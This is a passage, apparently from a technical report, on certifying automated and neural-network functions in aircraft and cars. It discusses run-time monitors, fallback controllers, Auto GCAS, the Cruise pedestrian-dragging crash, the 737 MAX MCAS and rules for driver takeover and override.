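The strongest argument for certifying advisory functions now is that they can prevent accidents without taking control away from the pilot. If the pilot of a small aircraft fails to see one in four aircraft on a collision course and a camera system misses one in five, both will miss only one in 20, provided their misses are independent. The system doesn't have to be nearly perfect to be worth having, and a long delay in certifying it would leave pilots relying on their eyes alone.

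Approving simple functions would also give regulators practice. Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude adviser needed only DAL D, one level below the runway system, but the company still had to document the network's ODD, training data and performance. The FAA did not relax these requirements even though the adviser was a small part of a larger system. By working on this case, the company and the regulator agreed on what evidence a neural network needs, which they might not have managed by discussing standards in the abstract. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected Europe's first approvals to be for systems that warn of runway overruns, followed by traffic detection.

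The strongest argument for waiting is that the pilot may not be an independent check. In the traffic example, suppose that pilots look outside less because they have the camera system, and so miss half of the other aircraft. Together, the pilot and the system miss one in ten, which is still an improvement. If the pilots stop looking altogether, they miss the one in five that the camera misses, only slightly better than the one in four they missed without it. A slightly worse camera would then make flying more dangerous than having no camera. The developer can measure the camera's misses before certification, but it may take years of ordinary flying to discover how much pilots rely on it.

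The methods are also immature. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on verification methods, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems confidently. A company that certifies a function now might have to repeat much of the work when the standards are published, or do it separately for Europe and the United States. The European Cockpit Association considers systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand how they reach their decisions. Applied strictly, this would exclude most large neural networks, however well they performed in tests.

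Delay is hard to justify for the cruise-altitude adviser, because bad advice mostly wastes fuel and the pilot has plenty of time to reject it. The runway display is a harder case because it is more useful in haze, when the pilot has less chance of spotting an error. On a clear day, the pilot can easily see that an outline is wrong but doesn't much need it. An authority could approve the display for clear days first, but years of good results in clear weather would be weak evidence of how it performs in haze.

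## On-board monitors and automatic fallbacks

In the last example, a run-time monitor blanks the runway display if the network's result disagrees with the aircraft's satellite position. A run-time monitor is a separate function that checks a system during operation and can trigger a safer response. In run-time assurance, a simple function similarly checks a complex one that steers, brakes or flies the vehicle, and takes over before the vehicle crosses a safety limit. Engineers can verify the simple function by conventional methods even when they can't verify the complex one.

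The idea is older than today's neural networks. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to the "simplex architecture" of 1998, in which a simple, well-verified controller protects a more capable one. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 similarly runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747.

### Limit, monitor, switch and backup

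*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the standards body ASTM, sets out the parts of a system with on-board monitors and automatic fallbacks. ASTM wrote it with drones in mind, but the same parts work in a car.

For example, the designers of a robotaxi with a learned planner first define a limit that the car must never cross, such as touching an obstacle. They then set a trigger threshold inside that limit, which leaves enough room to recover. A monitor continuously compares the car's state with the threshold. If the car crosses the threshold, a switch disconnects the planner and connects a backup controller, which might brake in the lane. An input manager checks the data before the monitor and the backup controller use them.

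The planner can be software that nobody could certify by conventional means, provided that the monitor, switch and backup around it can be certified that way. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that these three parts must meet the assurance level that the planner's task would otherwise require, such as DAL A. In return, the developer can update the planner without repeating as much of the certification. EASA is stricter, since it would still require the runway network to meet DAL C despite the satellite check.

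The system protects the car only where both a monitor and a backup work. If the monitor's lidar fails in dense fog and the backup can't brake safely on ice, the car is unprotected in either condition. Designers then have to add another monitor or backup, or keep the car out of those conditions.

Engineers disagree about how much verification the backup needs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that concentrates verification on the backup, the monitor and the switching logic. The other school makes no assumptions about the backup. Its systems keep computing safe paths during operation and can always return to the most recent one. This approach allows a more capable backup, but engineers must still verify the software that decides whether a path is safe.

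### When to switch

A robotaxi is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup needs 0.3 seconds to start braking and then slows the car at 6 m/s². The distance it needs is

d = vt + v² / 2a = 15 × 0.3 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 4.5 + 18.75 ≈ 23 m

The monitor must therefore trigger with at least 23 metres left. This assumes perfect measurements, and each source of error widens the margin:

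| What the rule allows for | Trigger distance |
|---|---|
| Perfect measurements | 23.3 m |
| The car may be 1 m/s faster than measured | 26.1 m |
| The obstacle may also be 2 m closer than measured | 28.1 m |
| The monitor also checks only every 0.1 seconds | 29.7 m |

On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the last figure rises to about 40 metres.

A wide margin causes needless hard braking in ordinary driving. Suppose the planner brakes smoothly at 3 m/s² and stops 3 metres behind a queue. Under the 23-metre rule, the monitor never triggers the backup. With all the margins included, it does so when the car has slowed to about 20 km/h, because the rule then requires slightly more than the 8.4 metres left. The team could shrink the distance margin at short range if it can show that the sensor is more accurate there.

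The team also has to decide when the planner gets control back. After braking briefly, the car needs less room, so it is back on the safe side of the threshold. If the planner resumes immediately and accelerates, the monitor triggers again, and the passengers feel a series of jolts. ASTM calls this chattering. To prevent it, the team might return control only after the car has spent two seconds with at least 10 metres more room than it needs. If that never happens, the backup stays in control and stops the car.

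Such a monitor could have prevented the collision at dusk. The network detected the pedestrian so late that the car had only 12 metres left to brake. At 50 km/h the basic rule triggers with 20 metres left, which is just enough to stop. The rule takes one line of arithmetic, but it works only if the monitor has a reliable distance to the pedestrian. The hard part is detecting someone in a dark coat without using the network that detected her too late.

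### What a monitor can check

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends that monitors cover sensor data, context, data flow, the model's operation (such as delays) and its outputs. A team can choose among four main kinds of check.

A monitor can check the planned path for collisions and impossible manoeuvres. Waymo's separate validation layer does this, but the learned model also supplies some of the signals it uses. If the layer had no other source of information about obstacles, it would approve a path through a pedestrian whom the model had missed. Waymo doesn't say what other sources the layer has.

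Checking the ODD is easier, because speed, location and time of day are simple to measure. But this check doesn't catch errors made inside the ODD. A robotaxi approved for dusk is still inside its ODD when it fails to detect the person in the dark coat. Sensor-health checks look for dirt on a lens, missing lidar points or a frozen image. They would also miss this error, because the camera was working.

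The fourth kind of monitor checks for inputs unlike the training data. In principle, it could flag the dark coat if few training images contained one. But a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one, so unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error.

### False alarms and measured results

A monitor that checks once a second and raises one false alarm per thousand checks produces 3.6 false alarms an hour, or one about every 14 kilometres at 50 km/h. In the earlier example of emergency braking, the team could accept one false braking event per 100,000 kilometres, a rate about 7,000 times lower.

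The team could make the car respond only after two alarms in a row, but successive errors are rarely independent, because whatever caused the first is usually still in view a second later. If they were independent, this would cut false alarms to about one every 280 hours. At 15 m/s, the car also travels 15 metres during the one-second wait. A better option is to match the response to the type of alarm, so that an unfamiliar image makes the car slow down a little and only the stopping-distance rule makes it brake hard.

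False alarms can also hurt people. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled its software in 2024. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* describes the risk that a car could brake unexpectedly and be hit from behind by a vehicle following closely.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how well three monitors caught a runway detector's errors. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the approach limits. The second compared brightness and three other image properties with the training data, and the third looked for unusual signals inside the network. The test used 2,212 synthetic images, and the detector was wrong on about 20% of them. The last column below is calculated from their results, which the table gives per 1,000 images:

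| Monitor | Errors caught, out of 202 | Good results rejected, out of 798 | Errors caught by rejecting as many images at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach limits | 46 | 159 | 41 |
| Image properties | 41 | 150 | 39 |
| Network signals | 40 | 66 | 21 |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 82 |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected so many images that random rejection would have done almost as well. The detector was still wrong on 18% of the images they accepted. Only the network signals did much better than chance. The comparison slightly understates the first monitor's performance, because it is supposed to reject every approach outside the limits, even when the detector gets the runway right. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too much for use in safety-critical systems.

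For driving, Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, monitor how far other vehicles stray from their predicted paths. One bad prediction means little, so their detector adds up evidence over time:

W_new = max(0, W_old + D − ζ)

D measures how unusual the latest block of prediction errors is, and ζ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when W exceeds a threshold b. With ζ at 0.05 and b at 0.3, if D is 0.15 for several blocks in a row, the alarm sounds at the fourth block. Doubling b delays it to the seventh. But the guaranteed average time between false alarms grows exponentially with b, so a modest delay can prevent many false alarms.

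When Guo and Su set the detector to catch 95% of unfamiliar situations, it also flagged 24% of normal cases on highways, 31% in mixed city traffic and 39% in dense city traffic. The best earlier method flagged 36% to 51%. The unfamiliar situations were recorded paths that Guo and Su had shifted by about half a metre on average, which was enough to more than double the prediction errors. They deliberately chose subtle changes, so the detector might do better with obvious ones. Even so, a car that braked at every alarm would brake too often for passengers to accept.

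Another approach is to predict the detector's mistakes directly. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to recognise photos in which an object detector would miss a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of a second, general-purpose vision network. When the monitor was set to reject 5% of the photos that the detector had handled correctly, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted photos, compared with 64.3% across all photos. Even in the accepted photos, the detector missed about one person in six. Some of the gain may come from rejecting crowded photos, where a detector is more likely to miss someone, but a car has to handle crowded streets. The test also used general photos rather than driving scenes.

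### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the best record of any automatic override covered here. It checks a human pilot, who is the complex function in ASTM's terms, and the autopilot is the backup. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from high g-forces. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

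Timing is the main design problem, because fighter pilots fly low on purpose. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s, losing 100 metres of height per second. Rolling level takes one second and so uses 100 metres, and the 5 g pull-up uses another 135, so an automatic system can wait until 235 metres above flat ground to act. A warning would have to allow two more seconds for the pilot to react, so it would have to sound at 435 metres. Between those heights, the warning would be useless to a pilot in full control and would get no response from an unconscious one.

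The system's designers ranked avoiding harm first, avoiding interference with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Pilots can override the system. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a 2010 test project. Engineers later adjusted the path predictions and height buffers to widen the protection and reduce nuisance activations. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on the absence of nuisance activations, on recoveries that resembled what a pilot would do, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

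Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. One of the pilots was a student who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre. The system began the recovery, and he regained consciousness in time to pull harder. Lockheed Martin's count depends on judging whether a pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is easy for an unconscious student and harder for a distracted pilot. It also leaves out unnecessary activations. Still, a retired F-16 pilot who works as a fighter aircraft expert at AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, says it has essentially solved ground collisions for the F-16 models that first carried it.

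The US Navy is about to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israel will fit the system to its F-16s, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported in December.

A car maker can't expect the same design to work as well. Auto GCAS doesn't need to recognise anything because terrain stays where the map shows it, but a car's monitor has to detect pedestrians who have just appeared.

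### When stopping is dangerous

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup has to keep it flying. A car's usual fallback is a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stable stop called the minimal risk condition. A Level 3 car may issue a takeover request first. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that a minimal risk condition may not be the safest option, despite its name.

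A car that stops in a motorway lane after a sensor fails can be hit from behind. If a driver approaching at 30 m/s (108 km/h) notices it 100 metres ahead, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², they will still hit it at about 56 km/h. Driving on slowly to the hard shoulder would probably be safer if the remaining sensors can cover the route, but a car that has lost all its sensors may have to stop where it is. Level crossings and tunnels need their own rules. The car therefore needs several fallbacks, and a way to choose among them that still works after the failure.

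### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board made the wrong choice in a crash that Koopman reconstructs from an investigation commissioned by Cruise. A woman was crossing the road against the signal as the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. The robotaxi sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed its lane, because its learned prediction software predicted that she would be out of the way before it reached her. Oncoming traffic then blocked her in the next lane, where the Nissan hit her.

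The robotaxi's software lost track of her within a second. The impact threw her into the robotaxi's lane. Immediate braking would have avoided her, but the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped, then one twentieth of a second later began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the collision-detection software chose whether the car should stay put or pull over, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It classified this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. Koopman adds that its diagnosis relied on tracking data from just before the impact, when the software had largely lost track of the woman and the car's body was hiding her from the lidar. A different check ended the dragging when it detected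 that a wheel was slipping and stopped the car, without identifying the cause. Without that check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that waiting for their confirmation would have prevented the dragging. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to move its cars quickly. But holding each car still for a minute after a collision would hardly affect traffic. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, and at that rate a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 300 miles a day would crash about once every two or three days.

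Cruise recalled the software in all 950 vehicles, and says the updated version would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that the flaw could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A trial of a million miles would therefore have had at most about a 10% chance of exposing the flaw. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its first reports to NHTSA. California suspended its permits three weeks after the crash, the chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

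### Shared sensors and fault injection

Cruise's collision detector failed because it depended on the same tracking as the driving software, while the wheel-slip check worked because it used a different signal. Suppose a network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and a monitor fails to catch one in 100 of those misses. Together they miss one pedestrian in 100,000. But if a tenth of the network's misses have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as a dirty lidar that both rely on, and the monitor still fails to catch one in 100 of the rest, they miss about one in 9,200. Even a monitor that caught all the rest would only reduce this to one in 10,000, so designers would gain more by giving the monitor its own sensor. ASTM allows them to combine several monitors that use different methods and inputs.

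Engineers test monitors by fault injection, in which they corrupt data, delay messages or disable parts, first in simulation and then on a track. They record whether the monitor reacts, how long it takes and whether the backup works. For example, they might freeze the lidar's distance reading at 40 metres while the car approaches a parked truck at 15 m/s. The stopping-distance rule will never trigger, because 40 metres is always enough to stop. The input manager should detect the fault, because the reading should fall by 3 metres every 0.2 seconds. If it catches all 300 such faults in a test, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of faults of that kind, but the result doesn't apply to other kinds.

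Dario and colleagues similarly corrupted their runway images with blur, fog and noise. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images. The monitor of network signals, which had done best on clean images, caught only 6% of those errors, probably because the noise disturbed the signals it relied on. The monitor of image properties caught all of them, but only by rejecting every image. With moderate frosted blur, the image-property monitor caught 16% of the errors, so testing only with noise would have made it seem far more reliable than it was.

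Testers should also inject the same faults into the monitor, the switch, the backup and any sensor that these share with the learned function. Fault injection doesn't require anyone to imagine what would cause a fault. Few teams would have written a scenario in which another car throws someone into a robotaxi's path, and Cruise staff called it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a crash. But a team that deleted pedestrians from the tracking data at random moments, including just before an impact, could have seen the simulated car pull over with a person underneath.

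## Drivers and pilots as supervisors: takeover and override

The Cruise robotaxi had nobody on board to notice what its software had missed, but most automated functions in cars and aircraft still rely on a driver or pilot to do so. A team validating such a function must therefore show that the person will notice a problem in time and can take control.

### Why people supervise reliable automation badly

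In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch for rare failures and take over when one happens. People struggle to stay attentive when almost nothing happens, and they take over badly once they no longer get regular practice. Bainbridge concluded that operators may need the most training for the most successful automated systems, which rarely require them to step in.

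She drew on Norman Mackworth's vigilance research from the 1940s. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, although they had nothing else to do.

People are worse at catching automation failures when they have other work and the automation behaves consistently. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers a simulated flying task while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught 82% of the missed faults when the system's reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant, presumably because they had come to trust the system and stopped checking.

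Some of a pilot's skills fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and steer well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position, planning the next step and recognising a failed instrument, all of which a pilot needs to do when taking over from a malfunctioning autopilot.

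Bocharov (2021) describes two risks of Level 2 driver assistance. A poor system needs so many corrections that it makes driving harder. As the software improves, this risk falls, but the driver becomes more likely to stop supervising.

### How long a takeover takes

Most researchers measure takeover time from the request until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they were holding a phone or tablet.

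Drivers who take over quickly may still drive badly. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator either 5 or 7 seconds' warning of an obstacle. The drivers with less time acted about a second sooner, but they checked their surroundings less and drove worse. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) instead let 26 drivers take over whenever they felt ready. The median takeover time was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds.

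Drivers who take over from automation need time to understand the traffic around them. Lu and colleagues (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, and asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road. Placements became more accurate as clip length increased up to 7 to 12 seconds, and estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steady their steering.

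A car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres per second, so these times correspond to long distances:

| The driver has | Time after the request | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Begun to brake or steer, on average | 2.7 s | 98 m |
| Put down a book and taken over without hurrying | 6 s | 217 m |
| Worked out where the other cars are | 7–12 s | 253–433 m |
| Steadied the steering | 35–40 s | 1.3–1.4 km |

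Under UN Regulation 157, the rule on automated lane keeping, the driver normally has at least 10 seconds to take over before the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in that time. If its sensors detect a stationary truck 250 metres ahead, the driver has only 3.9 seconds to start braking, because stopping at 6 m/s² takes 109 metres. A driver who needs 6 seconds would hit the truck at about 108 km/h.

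The car therefore has to start braking when it issues a takeover request. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it will have covered 211 metres after 10 seconds and slowed to 22 km/h, so even a driver who takes the full 10 seconds to respond can stop in time. But braking this hard on a motorway in every uncertain situation will surprise the drivers behind, so designers prefer to use takeover requests for predictable events, such as the end of the mapped road.

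These times come mostly from simulators, and the best recent field evidence is about attention, not full takeovers. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who together drove a Tesla about 12,000 miles with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or one every 3 miles. They typically responded within about 3 seconds, usually by nudging the steering wheel, which silences the warning but doesn't require looking up. About half of the warnings went to people who already had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

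### What an assisted car must show and check

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems, in which the driver is always responsible. The car must show whether the system is active or on standby, what manoeuvre it is carrying out, and whether it has failed or is about to reach its limits. If the car also has an automated driving system, the driver must be able to tell the two displays apart, because a driver who confuses them could stop watching the road while using the Level 2 system.

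The system checks whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, and it uses a camera to check the direction of the eyes or head. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. If the driver doesn't respond to warnings, the system must escalate them and finally stop the car. These are the latest permitted times at speeds above 10 km/h, with the distance at 130 km/h:

| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
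|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s (181 m) | 5 s (181 m) |
| Stronger request with sound or vibration | 8 s (289 m) | 15 s (542 m) |
| Instruction to take control immediately | 13 s (469 m) | Not required |
| Car begins to stop by itself | 18 s (650 m) | 25 s (903 m) |

The system can delay its first hands-on request by up to 5 seconds if the driver is clearly watching the road. If the car has stopped itself more than once because the driver was inattentive, the system must stay off for the rest of the trip.

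A car may wait five seconds before warning a driver who looks away, which is a long time. In the Tempe crash, a car that waited the full five seconds would have given its first warning one second before impact. Manufacturers can have the car warn earlier, and an assessor should ask those that don't to explain why.

Drivers can also learn to stay under the 5-second limit, for example by repeatedly looking at a phone for 4 seconds and glancing up for 1 second. UNECE requires manufacturers to deal with repeated glances but lets them choose the method. A distraction study for the European Commission describes percentage road centre, a measure that would detect this pattern. It is the share of one minute that the driver's gaze spends within 8 degrees of the centre of the road. For the driver with the phone, it would be at most 20%.

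### Looking without understanding

Even a perfect gaze camera can't detect whether the driver understands what is happening. Victor and colleagues (2018) tested drivers on a track with a very reliable assistance system. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. After about 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the system did not avoid. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking straight at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

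This result matters for an update to the assisted driving rules that a UNECE working party endorsed in January 2026. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European road safety group ETSC, reports that the update allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel on motorways and allows the system to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without asking for confirmation. The main safeguard is a check that the driver is looking ahead. ETSC objects that someone can look at the road while thinking about something else.

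The track result supports ETSC's objection and shows that neither check proves a driver is ready. UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to Regulation 171 that current systems can't directly detect a mentally distracted driver. The track result doesn't show that hands-off driving is more dangerous than hands-on driving, since the drivers who crashed had their hands on the wheel.

### Handing over control at Level 3

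The new rules for automated driving are in UN Regulation 185, which is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the cybersecurity company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules distinguish features that need a fallback user from those that don't. A feature that needs one must check that this person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state.

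To count as "suitably engaged", the user must, among other things, look at the area relevant to driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance accepted in spring 2026 divides this area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. A glance at the instruments can therefore count towards readiness under this guidance, although it counts as looking away under Regulation 171. Under the guidance, the car should also continuously show the information a user needs to take over, for instance with ambient lighting or the colour of the dashboard.

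Several governments and ETSC want to close gaps in the adopted text, and GlobalAutoRegs summarises their proposals from September and October 2026. One gap is that the text doesn't clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. Another is that it could be read as requiring the car to give up control whenever the user asks.

Under the proposals, a handover might go like this. A car is approaching the end of its ODD while the user watches a film on the built-in screen. The car first tells the user to get ready. It then starts the handover with a light and a sound or vibration, and stops the film. If the user isn't re-engaging within the expected time, the warnings get stronger. The user has to be in a position to operate the controls, look at the relevant areas and respond appropriately. As the user begins to steer, the car gradually reduces its own steering, but it can increase it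 again if the car becomes unstable. If the time runs out first, the car cancels the handover and brings itself to a minimal risk condition.

The gradual transfer would help drivers during the 35 to 40 seconds they need to steady their steering. But the person and the system would both be steering for a time, and the car would have to distinguish a mistaken sharp turn from an attempt to avoid something. None of these proposals is law. The group that will consider them was due to hold its first official meeting on 7 December 2026, and its draft amendments are due by January 2029.

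### An override that only paused: the Boeing 737 MAX

An override can fail even when the pilot acts quickly. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which used conventional software, not a learned component. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two such sensors, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

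The pilots had three inputs that might have stopped it, and each did something different:

| Pilot's action | Effect on MCAS |
|---|---|
| Pull back on the control column | Did not stop it, although this stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s |
| Press the trim switch on the column | Stopped it, but it could start again 5 seconds after the pilot released the switch |
| Flip the two cutout switches | Stopped it for good, but also disconnected the electric motor, leaving a wheel to turn by hand |

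In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about 9 seconds. The captain countered the activations more than 20 times with the trim switch, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to offset them. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

If a pilot undoes only 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser moves a further degree in the wrong direction with every cycle, even though each correction seems to the pilot to work. Eventually the pilot can no longer hold the nose up with the column.

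When MCAS pushed the nose of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 down in March 2019, the crew knew about the cutout switches and used them to turn off the electric trim. But the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the stabiliser kept them from turning the trim wheel by hand. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

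Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once per event and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the column. An assessor can apply the same checks to a car, and should establish for each input a driver might use in an emergency whether it stops the automation, how long the effect lasts and what else it switches off.

### When a driver cancels the steering by accident

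Under Regulation 171, a driver needs at most 50 newtons of force, about the weight of 5 kilograms, to override the steering. If the driver brakes harder than the system does, the speed control is overridden and must stay off until the driver takes a separate action to resume it. Pressing the accelerator overrides the speed control only temporarily. The force limit ensures that weaker drivers can still steer, but if the wheel is too sensitive, a careless movement can switch off the steering assistance.

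NHTSA identified 467 relevant crashes in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024. In 111 of them, the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off the automatic steering. On these cars, turning the wheel hard enough turned off automatic steering but normally left the adaptive cruise control on. The car kept its speed, so a driver could easily believe it was still steering.

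The driver has little time to notice the mistake. If a car travelling at 110 km/h points 1 degree away from the direction of its lane, it moves sideways at about half a metre per second. With 0.85 metres on each side, it starts to leave the lane after 1.6 seconds. Designers can reduce the danger by fading out the steering assistance and giving a clear warning. Regulation 171 also mentions the option of keeping the assistance on while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

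In another 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes; it was at least 5 seconds in 59 of them and at least 10 seconds in 19. These numbers don't give a crash rate, because NHTSA didn't know how many drivers had intervened in time. But they show that the failures seen in simulators and on test tracks also happen on the road, and that a longer warning won't by itself prevent a crash if the driver isn't watching.

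### When the car should ignore a person

Robotaxi passengers are not trained to supervise the car, and one who grabs the wheel may be drunk, frightened or reaching for a phone. As an invented example, suppose passengers grab the wheel 1,000 times, and in 10 cases they have seen a danger that the software missed. If 5% of the other 990 grabs cause a crash when the car obeys, obeying leads to about 50 crashes, while ignoring every grab leads to at most 10. Obeying becomes the better choice only if passengers are right much more often or the grabs are much less dangerous.

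The car can still use the information. It could keep steering, slow down, pull over when it is safe and connect the passenger to support staff. Passengers also need a button to request a stop, so the software can choose a place away from a level crossing or tunnel.

Even trained people can override automation by accident. The Information reported in 2018 that a Waymo safety driver had fallen asleep and touched the accelerator, which switched off the automated system. The driver did not respond to the alerts, and the car hit the median. A system that required evidence that the driver was awake before giving up control would have kept driving. One proposal for Regulation 185 is based on this idea. For a feature that needs no fallback user, the car would begin a handover only if it could establish that the user was available to drive.

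The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that users should not become responsible while the system is driving. By that reasoning, if a car rejects a person's steering, the manufacturer should be responsible for the result, not that person.

Aircraft makers have disagreed for decades about whether pilots should be able to override the flight computer's limits. In normal operation, an Airbus airliner does not let the pilot bank or pull up beyond fixed limits. A Boeing 777 resists with increasing force but lets the pilot go further. The Airbus design is safer when the pilot makes a mistake but more dangerous when the computer does. Airbus reduces that danger by removing some of the limits when sensors or computers fail, but the same movement of the stick can then have a different effect in an emergency.

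### Testing the person along with the system

Teams test human oversight by putting people in a driving or flight simulator and staging a failure. *Simulation-based application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (Patel and Jung, 2025) describes a test in which a car can no longer detect the lane markings while it changes lanes. A volunteer sits at a gaming steering wheel connected to simulation software.

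1. The car warns the driver 6.04 seconds into the run.
2. If the driver doesn't respond, the car issues a takeover request at 7.96 seconds.
3. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre.
4. If the driver takes over, the tester records the time since the request and whether the driver steers too much or too little.
5. The tester checks whether the car left its lane.

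Patel and Jung count a takeover that takes more than 1.77 seconds as foreseeable misuse. The average in the 129 studies was 2.7 seconds, so by this limit the typical driver in them would be misusing the car. If most volunteers are too slow, the designers should make the car request a takeover earlier. ISO 21448 includes foreseeable misuse because the manufacturer has to deal with it, and a tester who just blames the driver defeats that purpose.

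Teams should also test deliberate misuse. In 2021, engineers at Consumer Reports hung a small weight on a Tesla's steering wheel and got the car to drive around a test track with nobody in the driver's seat. Other tests should cover a driver wearing sunglasses, one who is falling asleep, and one who has learned exactly how long the car allows between glances at the road.

Test users should reflect the people who will use the system and should not all be engineers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the guidance on Regulation 185. UNECE's experts removed references to user numbers from the explanation of how much testing of the fallback response is enough, though elsewhere they encourage manufacturers to justify their number of participants. If 30 volunteers all take over in time, testers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10% of similar users would fail.

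Volunteers in a simulator know that someone is watching them and expect something to happen, so they are probably more alert than a commuter who has owned the car for three months. They also can't get hurt, so some may take risks that they would avoid on the road. Recruiting more volunteers doesn't solve either problem. A team can hide the purpose of the test, wait an hour before the failure and use only each person's first takeover, but these measures don't reproduce months of reliable service.

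Casner and colleagues (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a 747 simulator on emergencies such as a stall. The pilots responded well when an emergency was presented as it had been in training, but their responses varied much more when it came unexpectedly.

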